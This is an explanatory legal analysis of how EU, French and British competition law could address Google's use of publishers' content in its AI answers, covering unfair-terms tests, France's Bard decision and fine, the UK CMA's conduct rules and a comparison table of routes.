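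An unfair price is one possible abuse. Under *United Brands* (1978), a case about bananas, a dominant seller's price is unlawful if it is excessive and also unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. Singh and Scott Morton apply the test in reverse to a buyer that pays too little. They compare the value Google gets from publishers' content with the traffic it returns and with the fees that other AI companies pay. But the Commission lost the pricing part of *United Brands* because it had not properly examined the company's costs, and valuing one site's contribution to an AI answer looks harder than calculating the cost of bananas.

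Unfair terms are the more promising ground. The Commission would have to show that a dominant firm imposed the terms, that they harmed its trading partners, and that they were unnecessary or disproportionate for any legitimate purpose. It used this test against Apple in 2024 for stopping music apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. Google's terms harmed publishers if the publishers lost visits and licence fees, and the Commission would not have to show that Google had promised them anything. Google's opt-out is useful evidence that the terms were unnecessary.

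Google may argue that its copying was lawful, because EU copyright law lets companies copy material for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved the right. But the EU's top court has held that terms can be abusive even where copyright law allows them, so lawful copying would not rule out abuse.

German and French regulators disagreed about a similar choice that Google gave publishers. After Germany gave publishers rights over excerpts in 2013, Google told them to permit free use or have their listings cut to headlines. Axel Springer refused and reported a 40% loss of traffic, and most others gave in. The German authority found no abuse, because Google, publishers and users all benefited from the excerpts. When Google offered French publishers much the same choice in 2019, the French authority concluded that they had no real choice and that the terms were probably unfair. So a regulator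 can treat a publisher's acceptance of a zero price as either a point in Google's favour or evidence of Google's power.

If the Commission finds an abuse, it can order Google to change its conduct and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also close the case by making Google's commitments binding. The Commission has no deadline, and no final decision had been reported by late 2026.

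### France's decision on Bard

The French authority's concern about excerpts led to much more specific duties. The authority ordered Google in 2020 to negotiate with publishers in good faith, and fined it €500 million in 2021 for failing to comply. In 2022 Google ended the main case by offering commitments, which the authority made binding. They included negotiating payment for press content on transparent terms and keeping those negotiations separate from its other dealings with publishers.

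The Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 24-D-03 of 15 March 2024* (2024) applied those commitments to Bard, Google's chatbot, since renamed Gemini. Google had used press content for Bard without telling publishers. Until Google launched Google-Extended in September 2023, publishers could keep their articles out of Bard only by also blocking them from Search, Google News and Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. The authority found that Google had linked AI use to the display of press content and made it harder for publishers to negotiate payment for that display.

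This is close to what Penske alleged, but the legal test was far easier to meet because the Autorité de la concurrence only had to show that Google had broken its commitments. Those commitments were a written promise of the kind Penske lacked, although Google had made them to a regulator and not to publishers.

Google agreed not to contest the findings. The €250 million fine covered the failures involving Bard as well as opaque payment offers, missing information and poor cooperation with the trustee who monitored the commitments. Google proposed corrective measures, but the authority did not release it from any of its duties. The commitments were to last five years from 2022, so they still applied in late 2026.

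The decision protects only press publishers and news agencies that hold rights under French law, which would leave out a company like Chegg. It also dealt with a separate chatbot, not AI Overviews.

### Britain's rules and the opt-out

Britain has gone furthest on AI Overviews, under a law that can apply to a company that has done nothing wrong. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give "strategic market status" to a company with substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic importance in a digital activity. The CMA gave Google that status in general search in October 2025. The designation lets the CMA impose rules of conduct, provided they are proportionate and serve aims such as fair dealing or open choices. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

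In June 2026, the CMA required Google to give publishers control over how their content appears in its AI answers. Google began testing its opt-out the same month. The International Bar Association's article *Artificial intelligence* quotes a blog post in which a Google manager said the company was listening to publishers and "engaging with regulators" such as the CMA.

Site owners worldwide can now use the opt-out, but only Britain is known to require it. In the United States, Google could withdraw the setting or make it less useful without breaching Mehta's judgment in the search case, which does not require Google to offer it. A British publisher could complain to the CMA about such a change, but an American publisher would be in Penske's original position, except that it could now point to a control Google had once thought workable.

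The British rules do not require Google to pay publishers. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google*, reports that Eugene Huang, an adviser to the AI company ProRata, called the CMA's decision "pretty historic" but said it did not give publishers everything they wanted. Speakers at the same event urged publishers to experiment with the opt-out control and said it would be a "travesty" if none did. Their urging suggests that leaving AI Overviews still seems risky while competitors stay in. The reported threat to exclude publishers that opt out from Google's AI deals is another reason to hesitate.

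Brazil may add another approach. According to the IBA, its competition authority is investigating how Google uses, displays, credits and earns money from journalism.

### What each route has to prove

None of these routes requires Google to have promised publishers traffic, but each puts something else in that promise's place.

| Route | What it drops | What it must prove instead | Position in late 2026 |
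|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's monopsony case (US, Section 2) | Google's promise of traffic and publishers' assent | Google's power as a buyer, coercion of publishers, and exclusion that harms competition | Proposal |
| Jing's case for AI developers (US, Section 2) | Any agreement with publishers | Google's market power, exclusion of AI rivals, and the developers' own injury | Proposal |
| Unfair price or terms (EU, Article 102) | An agreement and the exclusion of rivals | Dominance, and either an unfairly low price or harmful terms that Google does not need for a legitimate purpose | No final decision reported |
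| Decision 24-D-03 (France) | An agreement with publishers and fresh proof of abuse | Breach of the commitments Google gave the regulator | €250 million fine; commitments still binding |
| Conduct rules (UK) | An agreement and any past violation | Strategic market status, and a proportionate rule that serves one of the law's aims | Rules imposed; opt-out available |
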